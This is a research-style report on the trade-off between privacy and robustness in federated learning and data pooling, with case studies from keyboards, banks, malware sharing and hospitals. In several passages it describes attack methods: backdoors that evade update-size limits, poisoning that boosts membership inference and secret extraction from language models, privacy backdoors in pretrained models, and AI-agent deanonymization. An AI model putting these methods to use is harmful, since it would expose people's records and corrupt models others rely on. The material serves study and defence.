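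The survey becomes worthless when the share of liars approaches ε/√K, where K is the number of possible answers and a smaller ε means stricter privacy. For a question with 100 possible answers, such as which of 100 websites people visit most, that is roughly 10 per cent of participants at ε = 1 and 1 per cent at ε = 0.1. The formula leaves out constants that could change these figures considerably, but stricter privacy and more detailed questions both reduce the share of liars needed to ruin the survey.

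### Three sources of error

Allouah and colleagues extended the analysis to training a model over many rounds, with a server that follows the rules but may try to learn about the contributors' data. Each contributor adds enough noise to protect every one of its records from the server and from the other contributors. The error is the amount by which the finished model's average loss on the honest contributors' data exceeds the lowest possible loss. Allouah and colleagues proved that, ignoring constants and logarithms, the error must be at least

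d/(ε²nm²) + f/(ε²nm²) + fG²/n.

The symbols mean the following:

- n is the number of contributors, and f is the number who may be dishonest, which must be less than half.
- m is the number of records that each contributor holds.
- d is the number of parameters in the model.
- ε is the privacy measure, as before.
- G measures how much the honest contributors' data differ from one another.

The first term is the loss caused by privacy alone, and it remains even if every contributor is honest. The last is the loss caused by robustness alone, which arises because the server can't always tell a dishonest contributor from an honest one with unusual data. The middle term is the additional loss caused by having both, and it disappears if there are no dishonest contributors or no noise.

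The first two terms have the same denominator, so the privacy term is d/f times as large as the combined term. For a model with a million parameters and two dishonest contributors, it is 500,000 times as large, so having both adds little beyond the privacy term. For simple statistics, the combined term is the larger one. If 10,000 phones each report a single number and 100 of them are dishonest, the combined term is 100 times the privacy term.

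If every contributor supplies ten times as many records, the first two terms fall a hundredfold, but the last doesn't change. Recruiting more contributors reduces the privacy term, but it reduces the other two only if the newcomers are more honest than the existing contributors, since both terms depend on the dishonest share f/n.

The proof uses the simple task of estimating an average and requires a small ε. Allouah and colleagues also designed a training method that nearly reaches the bound for a broad class of well-behaved problems. In each round, the server looks for the n − f updates with the least spread, measured in the direction in which they vary most, and averages them. Familiar rules such as the median have a weaker guarantee, in which the combined term is d times larger and so exceeds the privacy term by a factor of f.

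The search is practical only with a small number of contributors. If two of ten contributors are dishonest, there are 45 groups to check, but if ten of 100 are dishonest, there are about 17 trillion. Researchers have since found a faster variant.

The same conflict arises without a server. In *On the Tradeoff between Privacy Preservation and Byzantine-Robustness in Decentralized Learning*, Ye, Zhu and Ling (2023) studied networks in which participants exchange noisy models directly with their neighbours. They found that the noise increases the error caused by defending against dishonest neighbours, and that the size of the increase depends on which robust rule is used.

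### Why a trusted collector does better

The finding that privacy and robustness can support each other assumes a trusted collector, so these results don't contradict it. A trusted collector can compare updates before any noise is added, discard the outliers, and then add noise once to the result. Without one, every contributor adds noise before sending an update, which makes malicious updates harder for the server to detect.

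A trusted collector also needs much less noise, about 1/(εn) for an average of n values. If the contributors add the noise themselves, each must add about 1/ε, and averaging reduces this only to 1/(ε√n). With 10,000 contributors, the average is 100 times noisier than with a trusted collector. An attacker who contributes data can leave out its own noise, but it cannot control noise that the collector adds.

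### Performance on unseen data

The bound of Allouah and colleagues applies to a model's performance on its training data, but users care about how it performs on new data. The difference between the two is called the generalisation error. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, July 2026) shows that privacy does not always make it worse.

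Researchers have analysed an attack with two stages. The dishonest participants first behave normally and watch the honest updates to work out whether a certain record is in the training data (membership inference). They then use the answer to design harmful updates that make the model depend heavily on that record.

With a little noise, the attackers can still detect the record. The noise also spreads out the honest updates, so a harmful update can more easily pass as normal. More privacy therefore increases the generalisation error at first. Beyond a certain level of noise, the attackers can no longer tell whether the record is there, and more privacy then reduces the generalisation error, eventually to zero.

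Boudou and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in experiments with seven participants who each had 200 records. Usually one participant was dishonest. The pattern was clear for simple classifiers of artificial data and handwritten digits. It was similar but harder to interpret for a neural network trained on photographs, a case the theory doesn't cover.

A model can have a generalisation error of zero and still be bad. If it guesses among ten classes, it is right 10 per cent of the time on both old and new data, so there is no gap between the two. The total error on new data is at most the generalisation error plus the error from training, and privacy and robustness still conflict in the error from training. Very strong privacy therefore removes the generalisation error, but the noise it requires increases the error from training. Boudou and colleagues add that the privacy levels people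 use in practice are usually in the weaker range, where more privacy increases both errors.

### Proving that a hidden update is within bounds

The server can check an update without seeing it if the contributor supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about a secret is true and reveals nothing else. The contributor first sends a commitment, which locks in the update without disclosing it, and then proves that the committed update is no larger than an agreed limit. For example, the contributor can prove that a number is between 0 and 15 by showing that it can be written with four binary digits.

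Lycklama and colleagues built such a system, RoFL, which can limit the overall size of an update and its largest single entry. They chose size limits because proving that an update is within them takes far fewer resources than running a full robust rule on hidden data. A good limit is close to the size of honest updates, which shrink as training proceeds. In their experiments, they set it at 1.5 times the median size that contributors reported. The median stays reliable even if almost half of them misreport. A limit that is too tight slows learning, because honest contributors have to shrink their updates.

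*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) reports the overhead of a newer system. Earlier systems such as RoFL had to abandon a sum when they detected cheating, but Armadillo removes the cheater and continues. The figures below are for one training round with 1,000 contributors.

| | About 1,000 parameters | About 16,000 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time per contributor | 1.1 seconds | 15 seconds |
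| Data sent per contributor | 166 KB | 660 KB |

The whole round took 37 to 55 seconds in simulations, including about 36 seconds of waiting for slow connections. The best earlier system with the same protection, ACORN-robust, needed at least 203 to 341 seconds, mainly because it exchanges messages 9 to 13 times per round instead of three. Ma and colleagues measured computing time on a recent Apple M4 processor, so an older phone would take longer.

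This overhead is acceptable for small models. VaultGemma, with one billion parameters, is about 60,000 times larger than the largest model in the test, and Ma and colleagues say they did not design the system for large language models. Their privacy guarantee assumes that the server follows the protocol. A server that deviates from it could trick the helpers who unlock the sum into revealing an honest contributor's key.

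### What a bounded update can still do

A valid proof shows that an update is small enough, but the update may still be dishonest, like those from the fake hospitals with reversed labels. In Armadillo, attackers can submit any false value within the permitted range.

Size limits stopped the early backdoors. When Lycklama and colleagues applied one, an attacker who took part in a single round failed to install a backdoor, even with methods designed to get around the limit. An attacker who took part in every round also failed if the target was a common kind of input, and the attack's success rate stayed below 10 per cent throughout training.

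The limit did not stop attacks on rare inputs. One attack taught the model to read 7s written in the European style as 1s, and another taught it to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. With one attacker in every round, the first worked half the time after 75 rounds, and the second reached that rate after 500. Honest contributors had few or no such images, so their updates did little to correct the model. Adding a small pattern of pixels to common images made them rare too, and the attack then worked much better on them. The same weakness lets a backdoor survive in a large dataset.

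More attackers also weaken the protection. In the digit experiment, backdoors on common inputs almost never worked when attackers made up 6.6 per cent of the participants in each round, but worked more than half the time at 26.7 per cent.

Lycklama and colleagues consider these persistent attacks unlikely in large deployments. A server that picks a few phones at random from many millions will seldom pick the same attacker twice, so the attacker would need to control more than 1 per cent of all the phones. A group of ten hospitals doesn't have this protection, because each hospital normally takes part in every round. Size limits therefore suit phones better than small groups of institutions, which would gain more from comparing their updates.

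### Small groups, separate servers and protected hardware

Contributors can give up a little privacy so that the server can inspect their contributions in small groups. In *FedGT*, Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2023) borrow an idea from medical testing, where a laboratory mixes several blood samples and tests the mixture. The server runs secure aggregation in overlapping groups and checks each group's sum for signs of poisoning.

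Suppose A, B and D form one group and B, C and E another. If the first group's sum looks wrong and the second's looks normal, B is probably honest and the suspects are A and D. More groups would narrow the list further. The server then leaves out the suspects and trains with everyone else.

The size of the groups sets the balance between privacy and detecting attackers. A group of one is ordinary federated learning, in which the server sees every update. A single group containing everyone is full secure aggregation, in which the server can't identify anyone. Overlapping groups must be chosen carefully, because a server that knows the sum for A, B, C and D and the sum for A, B and C can subtract one from the other to get D's update. In the example with five contributors, no combination of the two sums isolates fewer than three people, so each has as much privacy as in a secure sum of three.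 The method fails if every group contains an attacker, because it then flags everyone.

Several servers working together can run full robust rules on hidden updates. In PRoVeFL, built by Kasyap and colleagues, contributors send encrypted pieces of their updates to two or more servers, which can decrypt only by working together. The system multiplies the values by the same secret random number before the servers decrypt them. If the number is 7, then 3, 4 and 50 become 21, 28 and 350. The servers can still see which value is the outlier, so they can sort and compare at ordinary speed. Kasyap and colleagues report that PRoVeFL runs up to 100 times faster than Prio and 10 times faster than ELSA, two earlier systems that split trust between servers.

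Multiplying by a common number preserves the ratios between values, so the servers may learn more than they would from a sum alone. The privacy guarantee also fails if all the servers collude. Ma and colleagues doubt that contributors can rule out collusion when one organisation owns all the servers, and say that companies have consistently used a single server.

Trusted hardware offers another way to inspect updates. Contributors encrypt their updates so that only a protected area of the server's processor can read them. A program inside that area applies a robust rule and releases only the result. Lesaignoux and colleagues mention SEAR as one such system. Because the program works on readable updates, it can sort and compare them. It could also add the noise itself, so that attackers couldn't skip it and the group would need far less of it. Contributors would have to trust the processor's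 maker and the program instead of the organisation that collects their data.

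## How does sharing data expose people?

Hiding contributors' data makes dishonest contributors harder to stop, so it matters how exposed people would be without that protection. Adding more data reduces some privacy risks and increases others.

### Finding people in records without names

Removing the names from a dataset often doesn't make it anonymous. *AgentDoxx* (2026), a study of how AI agents re-identify people, cites Latanya Sweeney's finding from 2000 that ZIP code, gender and date of birth single out about 87 per cent of Americans. Two genders and 80 years of birthdays allow about 58,000 combinations, more than the number of residents in most ZIP codes. Anyone with a second list that pairs these details with names, such as a voter roll, can match the two.

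Ordinary writing used to be harder to match to people than tables were, but language models have changed that. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took the profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, whose identities they knew because the users had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and account handles, then gave the profiles to an AI agent with web access. The agent named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, for $1 to $4 per profile. People who link to their LinkedIn pages are probably easier to find than those who try to stay anonymous, so the risk to a typical user may be lower.

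A person's exposure falls slowly as more people join a dataset, but rises quickly as that person contributes more. In another test, the attack started from a LinkedIn profile and looked for the same person's Hacker News account. It found 68.3 per cent of people among 1,000 candidates and 55.2 per cent among 89,000, when set so that 90 per cent of its matches were right. The amount each person had written mattered far more. When the researchers split film fans' Reddit posts into two accounts each, the attack linked 3.1 per cent of users who had mentioned one film in both accounts, and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

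### Models that repeat their training text

A model can reveal personal details to people who never see its training data. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Hubble* by inserting biographies of invented people into web text, some once and others up to 256 times. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on datasets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens that contained the same insertions. For the same number of copies, models trained on the larger dataset generally remembered less.

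Repetition can overcome this dilution. Even in the larger model trained on 500 billion tokens, membership inference was almost perfect for biographies that appeared 64 times, though it barely beat guessing for those that appeared once. The finished model no longer retained biographies that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but those that appeared only in the last quarter were easier to extract than biographies spread throughout.

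Adding more personal data can make each item more likely to leak, whereas adding general text can have the opposite effect. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, on Wikipedia text mixed with email addresses from the Enron collection. Each address appeared once. They gave each model 25,000 random prompts and counted the addresses in its replies. A model trained on half the addresses revealed 57, and one trained on all of them revealed 283, so doubling the number of addresses made the average one about two and a half times as likely to leak. Among the addresses in every model's training data, leaks rose up to about 7.5-fold as the researchers added other people's addresses.

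Shared names seem to explain much of this. In a related experiment, 177 addresses leaked only after the model was trained further on other text. When the researchers removed text with matching names from that later training, only 10 of the 177 leaked. So whether more data protects someone may depend on how closely it resembles that person's own record. Similarly, clean data strengthened a backdoor only when it resembled the poison.

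Deleting one person's data at their request can expose someone else. When Borkar and colleagues removed the leaked addresses and fine-tuned the original model again, it leaked other addresses that had been close to leaking before.

### Working out who was in the data

Membership inference usually gets harder as a dataset grows, because a model has limited room for individual records. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. A model with 1.56 billion parameters can therefore store about 5.6 billion bits. The table shows that capacity divided equally among the training sequences, and how well a simple attack distinguished them from sequences not used in training. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

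| Training sequences | Available storage per sequence | Attack score |
|---|---|---|
| 19 million | 297 bits | 0.96 |
| 77 million | 73 bits | 0.71 |
| 171 million | 33 bits | 0.55 |

Current language models train on so much text per parameter that, by this estimate, a simple attack on an average record would do no better than guessing.

Stronger attacks do somewhat better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to compare how they behave with and without a given record in their training data. Under typical training conditions, the attack ranked a record from the training set above an outside one less than 70 per cent of the time. For a model with 140 million parameters, the figure peaked at 75 per cent with about a million training examples and was lower for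 much smaller and much larger datasets. Enlarging a small pool could therefore make its records easier to detect at first.

Average risk also understates the risk to the most exposed people. *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (Tobaben, Ito and colleagues, 2024) examines image classifiers fine-tuned on sensitive data. In its simplified model, an attacker's advantage over guessing whether a record was in the training data shrinks with the square root of the number of examples per class, so halving it takes four times as many examples. In experiments, the advantage fell at a similar rate on average but more slowly for the most exposed record. Tobaben and colleagues estimate that protecting such records adequately would take an extremely large dataset, so a patient with an unusual scan can't rely on the dataset's size for protection.

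### Rebuilding records from federated updates

An update sent in federated learning may be enough to reconstruct the data used to compute it. Suppose a contributor has one record, the numbers 3 and 5, and part of the model multiplies each number by a weight and adds a constant. A training step changes the constant in proportion to the error, and each weight in proportion to the error times the input. If the constant changes by 0.2, the weights change by 0.6 and 1.0. Anyone who sees the update can divide 0.6 and 1.0 by 0.2 to recover 3 and 5.

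When an update comes from a batch of records, their effects add up, so this division gives only a blend. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, used ideas from error-correcting codes to separate the records. An attacker who only observed the updates from a single training step recovered 94 to 100 per cent of the photographs in ImageNet batches of up to 128. Earlier attacks of this kind recovered about half of a batch of 100, even when the attacker controlled the model's parameters.

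Other evidence suggests that some real systems are harder to attack. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) tested attacks that search for images that would have produced the observed update. These attacks failed against three object detectors trained in the usual way, and more complex image models were harder to attack. But Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi use a different method, which may work on systems that resisted the search. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) reports that attackers can also combine information from many rounds and that researchers have extended reconstruction to text.

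Adding contributors does little to protect privacy if the server can read each update separately, because each update mixes only one contributor's records. With secure aggregation, the server can read only the sum of the updates, so each additional honest contributor adds records that an attacker would have to separate. This privacy benefit depends on hiding individual updates, which also hides poisoned ones.

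### Using poison to expose other people

An attacker who can add records to a dataset can also use those records to learn about the others. Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) showed this for several kinds of model in *Truth Serum*. The simplest model labels a new scan by a vote among the three most similar scans in its training data.

Suppose a model labels a scan by majority vote among the three most similar scans in its training data. An attacker has a copy of a patient's scan and wants to know whether the training data includes it with the label "ill". The attacker adds two exact copies of the scan, one labelled "ill" and one labelled "healthy", and a very slightly altered copy labelled "healthy", then asks the model to label the original scan. If the patient's record is in the data, the three closest scans are the exact copies, and "ill" wins by two votes to one. If it isn't, the altered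 copy gets the third vote and "healthy" wins. This single query reveals whether the patient's record was included, as long as no other scan in the data is as similar as the altered copy.

Adding mislabelled copies of a record has a similar effect on neural networks, although they don't take such votes. A network usually gives the right label for a typical photograph a high probability, whether or not it trained on that photograph. Mislabelled copies lower this probability, so it is noticeably higher if the training data also includes the correctly labelled original.

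Tramèr and colleagues added eight mislabelled copies of each target photograph to CIFAR-10 training data, with each set of eight making up about 0.03 per cent of the training set. With false alarms limited to one in 1,000, their attack recognised 59 per cent of the target photographs that were in the training data, up from 7 per cent without poison. Among the 5 per cent of photographs that had been hardest to detect, four copies raised the figure from 0.1 to 43 per cent. The attack therefore does most harm to people whose records would otherwise be hard to detect.

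Poisoned data can also help an attacker extract secrets from a language model. In one experiment, researchers hid six-digit numbers in Wikipedia text and inserted 64 poisoned passages for each. The median number of guesses needed to find a number fell from 9,018 to 230, although the attacker also chose the text that came before each number.

An attacker who supplies enough of the data doesn't need to know anyone's record. One test simulated two organisations pooling equal amounts of data. When one gave all its images the same label, the share of the other's records it could recognise rose from 9 to 16 per cent, again with one false alarm in 1,000. Cryptography that hides each side's data wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker follows the protocol and learns from the finished model.

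*Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (2023) later reproduced the attack and tested a defence. It reports that poison raised the share of records recognised from 8.2 to 52.4 per cent, and that training the model to give less confident predictions cut that share to 0.3 per cent. *Privacy Backdoors* (2024) describes an attack that poisons a pretrained model instead, because attackers often can't add to a victim's sensitive data. A hospital that gives outsiders no access to its records could therefore still expose its patients by fine-tuning a model from an untrustworthy source.

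### Why differential privacy still limits the harm

Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn about a record, however much poison the dataset contains. The guarantee is based on comparing the results with and without that record, and it holds whatever the other records are, including poisoned ones.

Protecting one patient's record from an attacker involves a change to only one record, so the factor in the differential privacy guarantee is e^ε. Limiting what the same attacker can teach a model with 250 poisoned documents is much harder, because the factor grows to e^(250ε). A value of ε far too large to rule out a backdoor can therefore still protect the people in the data.

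Leaving aside δ, the share of training records that an attacker recognises can be at most e^ε times the false alarm rate, which is the share of other records wrongly identified as training records. If that rate is one in 1,000, the limit is 0.7 per cent at ε = 2, the level used for VaultGemma, and 40 per cent at ε = 6. At ε = 8, the result exceeds 100 per cent, so the formula gives no useful limit. Someone who appears in several records gets less protection, because the guarantee covers one record at a time.

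Limiting each record's influence without adding noise gives weaker protection. Tramèr and colleagues found that a moderate limit made the attack on chosen photographs much less effective, but did nothing against the attacker who supplied half the data. With a very strict limit, membership inference without poison was close to guessing, but poison still made it up to three times as effective. The strict limit also reduced the model's accuracy from 91 to 87 per cent.

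### Can protection make people more honest?

Protecting privacy could also improve the data, because people who fear exposure may refuse to answer or lie. Suppose 20 per cent of a clinic's visitors have an illness, and half of them deny it when asked directly. The clinic would then estimate that 10 per cent are ill, and asking more people wouldn't correct the error. If coin tosses reassured everyone enough to follow the rules, the estimate would be right on average, with a typical random error of about 3 percentage points for 1,000 visitors.

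If the coin tosses don't reassure anyone, they make the estimate worse. Suppose half of the ill visitors ignore the coins and always say "no". The clinic then estimates that only 5 per cent are ill, because correcting for the coin tosses also magnifies the effect of the false answers. In this example, the coins improve the average estimate only if they reduce the share of ill visitors who hide their illness from a half to less than a third.

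Even a few people refusing to share their data can do disproportionate harm to a dataset. If people with a rare or stigmatised illness are the most likely to refuse, the dataset loses the cases that sharing was supposed to add. Privacy protections could then improve coverage too, but only if they persuade these people to take part.

### When privacy and security favour the same choice

When anyone can contribute data, limiting who can do so often reduces both the privacy risk and the risk of poisoning, because strangers can add records that expose other people or mislead the model. Training order may also help with both. Models tend to forget personal details they see only early in training, and clean data weakens a backdoor most when it comes last. A developer could therefore train on unchecked web text first and finish with trusted text that contains no personal details.

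In a pool of known contributors, a dishonest hospital is easier to catch when each hospital supplies more data, but more data about each patient makes that patient easier to identify. The pool can reduce this conflict by recruiting hospitals with more patients instead of collecting longer histories from existing patients.

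## How do working data-sharing schemes handle the conflict?

Some organisations already share data on a large scale and have had to choose between inspecting contributions and keeping them private. Google trains its phone keyboard on what millions of people type, and security firms train malware detectors on files that strangers send in. Both systems are in daily use. Banks have so far tested working together to detect fraud and money laundering mainly on invented transactions. Hospitals train joint models on real patients' records, but mostly for research.

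### Phone keyboards

Gboard, Google's keyboard, uses small language models to suggest words and correct typing. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google trained more than twenty of them. In each round, Google combined clipped updates from at least 6,500 phones and added noise. It also used secure aggregation for two of the models, which made training notably slower. For the other models, the server received each phone's update separately.

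In Google's newer system, phones upload encrypted typing data to protected hardware. Daly and colleagues report that whoever runs the training can see which uploads a program uses in each round, but not what they contain. The decryption keys also expire, after 30 days in one example. Users still have to trust the hardware, and current versions have known weaknesses.

Anyone with a phone can feed false typing into this system, but they have little to gain. An attacker might make the keyboard suggest a brand name or an insult, which most users would ignore. The clipping and noise also limit such attacks. In 2023, the noise affecting any particular change to the model was typically seven times the largest update one phone could send, so a single dishonest phone had no visible effect. But if 1 per cent of the 6,500 phones in a round worked together, their 65 updates could add up to about nine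 times the noise.

The new system also reduces the influence of an attacker who keeps a roomful of phones plugged in. The old system could use phones only while they were charging and on wifi, so phones that were available more often took part more often. Now every upload counts equally. In one English model, no phone took part in more than 3 of 5,000 rounds, whereas the old system would have allowed 8. The program inside the hardware could in principle also compare uploads and drop suspicious ones, but Google publishes the program, so attackers could study much of how it identifies them.

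Google measured the benefit by comparing new models with the ones they replaced, not with models trained on a single phone's data. In five European markets, the 2023 models replaced older ones based on counts of word sequences, and people picked the suggested words 3 to 8 per cent more often. Where the new models replaced neural networks trained without differential privacy, the difference was less than half a per cent in either direction.

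In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, the new system's best model used a third of the old model's privacy budget, the limit on privacy loss, and people typed just as fast. Google states this budget as ρ, which grows roughly with the square of ε. It fell from 0.641 to 0.215, which corresponds to a fall in ε from about 8.3 to about 4.7 if δ is one in ten billion. One phone's entire contribution can therefore make any result at most about 100 times as likely, down from about 4,000 times.

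Much of this improvement came from controlling when each phone's data enters the training, which is easier when the data is already on the server. The new system also reaches more people. For a Japanese model, it collected data from 17.8 million phones in about six days, while the old system had used 8.5 million in 38 days of training. A given number of hostile phones is therefore a smaller share of the total.

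### Banks looking for criminals

Money launderers move funds through many banks, so each bank sees only a fragment of the scheme. In Project Aurora, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, 2023) tested whether banks could find more launderers by working together. It used synthetic data covering more than 155,000 accounts at 29 institutions in six countries, according to BIS's *Project Aurora Phase 2*. The last column of the table compares the number of false alarms with the number that fixed rules produced at a single bank.

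| Arrangement | Launderers found | Reduction in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One bank, fixed rules | up to 25% | – |
| One bank, machine learning | over twice as many | about 40% |
| National pool | about 60% | close to 80% |
| Federated learning, no transactions shared | slightly under 70% | 40% |
| National pools linked by federated learning | 70% | over 75% |
| Cross-border pool | about 75% | 80% |

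In BIS's headline result, machine learning on data pooled across borders found up to three times as many launderers as fixed rules at a single bank, with up to 80 per cent fewer false alarms. Some of that gain came from machine learning, which a bank could adopt without sharing data. Machine learning at a single bank found roughly half the launderers. Sharing raised this to three-quarters at best, which is still a large gain.

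Federated learning reduced false alarms no more than a single bank's own machine learning did. The banks trained a model together, but each could run it only on its own transactions, so nobody could follow money from one bank to the next. This kind of detector needs more data than one bank holds, both in training and in use, and federated learning helps only with training.

The cross-border pool would hold every participating bank's transactions. To protect them, BIS first tried to encrypt everything, but the encrypted data was too large to process. It then encrypted only the account identifiers, in a form that software can still compute on, and had each bank add noise to the rest of the data before sending it. The best model found about 80 per cent of launderers in unprotected data and 75 per cent in protected data. BIS warns that the protected data isn't anonymous, since anyone with the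 decryption key, or enough outside information, might still identify a customer.

A more modest design shares only warnings. In BIS's *Project Hertha*, a joint study with the Bank of England, the operator of a payment system looks for suspicious patterns across all banks and tells each bank which of its accounts look risky. The operator already handles the payments, so the banks send it no extra private data, though they must report back on whether its warnings were right. On synthetic data for 1.8 million accounts, the operator alone found 39 per cent of illicit accounts and the banks alone found 44 per cent. With the operator's warnings, the banks found 12 per cent more, or about 49 per cent of the total. For laundering patterns that were not in the models' training data, the improvement was 26 per cent.

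The payment network Swift (2025) ran a cleaner comparison with 13 banks, in which a federated model was twice as effective at finding known frauds as a model trained on one bank's data. But the ten million transactions were also artificial. Swift planned a second phase with real ones, and its live service for flagging suspicious payments is a separate product. BIS's *Project Aurora* (2025) listed Aurora's second phase as ongoing in July 2025, when BIS was still collecting case studies of real deployments.

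Banks are licensed and easy to identify, but this gives limited protection because launderers are their customers and can add records to the pool just by moving money. A launderer could make many harmless payments in an unusual pattern, so that the detector learns to treat the pattern as innocent, and later use it for dirty money. The projects reported how well their models found launderers who were hiding, which is a different problem from dealing with launderers who try to change what a model learns.

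Real data would also contain many false labels that nobody planted. The Hertha models worked best when they learned from confirmed past cases, and in invented data every case is labelled correctly. In real data, an undetected launderer's account is labelled innocent. Hertha's report cites a Europol estimate that countries intercept less than 2 per cent of illicit funds. A model trained on pooled real transactions would therefore learn to treat much laundering as normal business, and adding more banks that miss the same kinds of laundering wouldn't correct that.

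### Security firms sharing malware

Training a good malware detector takes tens to hundreds of millions of labelled programs, according to *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020). Harmless programs are especially hard to cover because they come in so many versions and include software that companies write for their own use. Security firms therefore often get files from platforms where anyone can submit them. The platform scans each file with several antivirus engines and shares it with the results. *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers* (2020) reports that such platforms receive millions of files a day.

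The firms that train on these files can read them, and need to, because a detector learns from a file's exact contents. Adding noise to the files or hiding them would defeat the purpose. The people who submit files therefore lose privacy. A suspicious PDF might be somebody's invoice or medical letter, and submitting it gives its contents to every firm that gets data from the platform. Threat reports reveal less, but they can also contain personal data.

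Malware authors have a reason to poison this data, and the platforms accept their files as readily as anyone else's. Severi and colleagues showed that an attacker can poison a detector's training data without fooling the antivirus engines. The attacker submits harmless programs that share an unusual feature, and the engines label them correctly. A detector trained on them may learn that the feature is a sign of safety. The attacker then adds the same feature to malware, and the detector lets it through.

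Cross-checking each file by having many engines vote on it can catch only false labels. In this attack every label is true, and the attacker poisons the data by choosing which files to submit. The attack worked on detectors for Windows programs, PDFs and Android apps, and the defences that Severi and colleagues tried didn't reliably stop it. Firms want open collection because legitimate software is so varied, but that variety also keeps a few thousand odd but harmless files from standing out. These were laboratory attacks on research datasets, so they don't show that anyone has poisoned a commercial detector this way.

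An attacker can make the backdoor harder to notice by using it to protect only their own malware, as in *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022). The detector still catches other criminals' programs, so its scores in ordinary tests hardly change. The attacker also has no commercial reason to protect competitors' malware.

Firms have some protection against poisoned data because they usually train their detectors in-house and can combine the shared files with a smaller set that their own staff have checked. But there are far too many shared files to check them all, since checking takes specialists and special tools. For threat reports, a firm can wait until several independent sources report the same address before blocking it. This makes it harder to get an innocent company blocked with a false report, but it gives real attackers more time.

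The gain from sharing malware is harder to measure than the gain from pooling bank data. The amount of data firms use suggests they consider it necessary, but it doesn't show how much worse a detector would be if it were trained on only one firm's files. The sensor model by Swire and his co-authors doesn't show this either, because it is a calculation about network attacks, not a measurement of malware detectors.

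### Hospitals training a joint model

The Cancer AI Alliance connects four American cancer centres: Fred Hutch, Dana-Farber, Memorial Sloan Kettering and Johns Hopkins. It opened its federated learning platform in 2025 with eight research projects and data on more than a million patients, according to Dana-Farber. Each centre removes identifying details from its records, and only summaries of what the models learn there leave its firewall, according to GeekWire's *Cancer AI Alliance says new tech platform will speed breakthroughs*. Fred Hutch (March 2026) described one researcher's plan to predict which patients with cancer in their bones would benefit most from early radiation. He would choose a model using his own centre's records, then send it to the other centres for training.

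The US National Cancer Institute (NCI) is building a similar network. It tested connections with three centres in 2025. According to NCI's *Federated Learning* (2026), it is now paying four centres to combine small sets of extra parameters that each centre trains on its own data. In an earlier and much larger project, hospitals trained a model to outline brain tumours on scans (Pati, Baid and colleagues, *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, 2022). That project drew on 71 sites around the world, according to *OpenFL*, a description of the software it used.

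These schemes protect privacy mainly by limiting what leaves the hospital. Unlike Google's ρ, those limits do not quantify what a finished model reveals. Hospitals often care at least as much about controlling what happens to their data afterwards. *Embedding-Based Federated Learning with Runtime Governance for Iron Deficiency Prediction* (2026) describes a project between a Dutch hospital and the British blood service. Neither could have taken part without software that enforced the rules on data use and kept a record for auditors.

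Every member of such a group is a known institution with little to gain from a bad cancer model, but an intruder or an angry employee could still falsify records. Intel's OpenFL software can run inside protected hardware at each hospital, which lets the server confirm that the right program produced an update. This prevents tampering with the program, but the program will still learn from false records.

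Hospitals can get better models by training them together, as two studies found. In *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026), 24 of 25 centres got a better model from federated training than from their own data alone, and those with the weakest models gained most. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) tested models at clinics that had not taken part in the training, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Federated training improved the score by 0.041 with three sites and by 0.097 with 50, but the best federated score was only about 0.6.

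Hospitals with plenty of data have less reason to join a data-sharing scheme. In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026), a hospital's own model matched or beat a model trained at two other sites once it was trained on enough local records. In *Federated Learning for Epileptic Seizure Prediction Across Heterogeneous EEG Datasets* (2025), each hospital's own model worked best on that hospital's patients but failed at other hospitals, where the shared model did better. A hospital that only wants to treat its usual patients might reasonably stay out, even though its data would help others.

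### When another hospital's data makes things worse

Honest data can also lower accuracy. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) trained models to predict which intensive-care patients would die, using records from 12 American hospitals. A model for one hospital scored 0.842 when trained only on that hospital's patients. Adding records from the three most similar hospitals raised the score to 0.855, while adding records from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. Adding a mixture from all the hospitals made no difference. The effect also depended on which hospital received the data. Records from one hospital raised the score by 0.08 at a second hospital and lowered it by 0.01 at a third.

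Shen and colleagues measured the similarity of two hospitals' records by training a simple classifier to tell them apart. A model from one hospital tended to work worse at the other when the classifier could separate their records more easily. The link was weak, with a correlation of −0.30, but comparing patients' age, sex and race was not a reliable guide. A hospital therefore can't reliably choose good partners by comparing these demographics alone.

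A better average can also hide lower accuracy for some patients. At the hospital where similar data raised the overall score, accuracy for the worst-served group of patients fell from 75 to 50 per cent. At another hospital, the same method raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 58 to 83 per cent. The groups were small, so chance may explain much of both changes.

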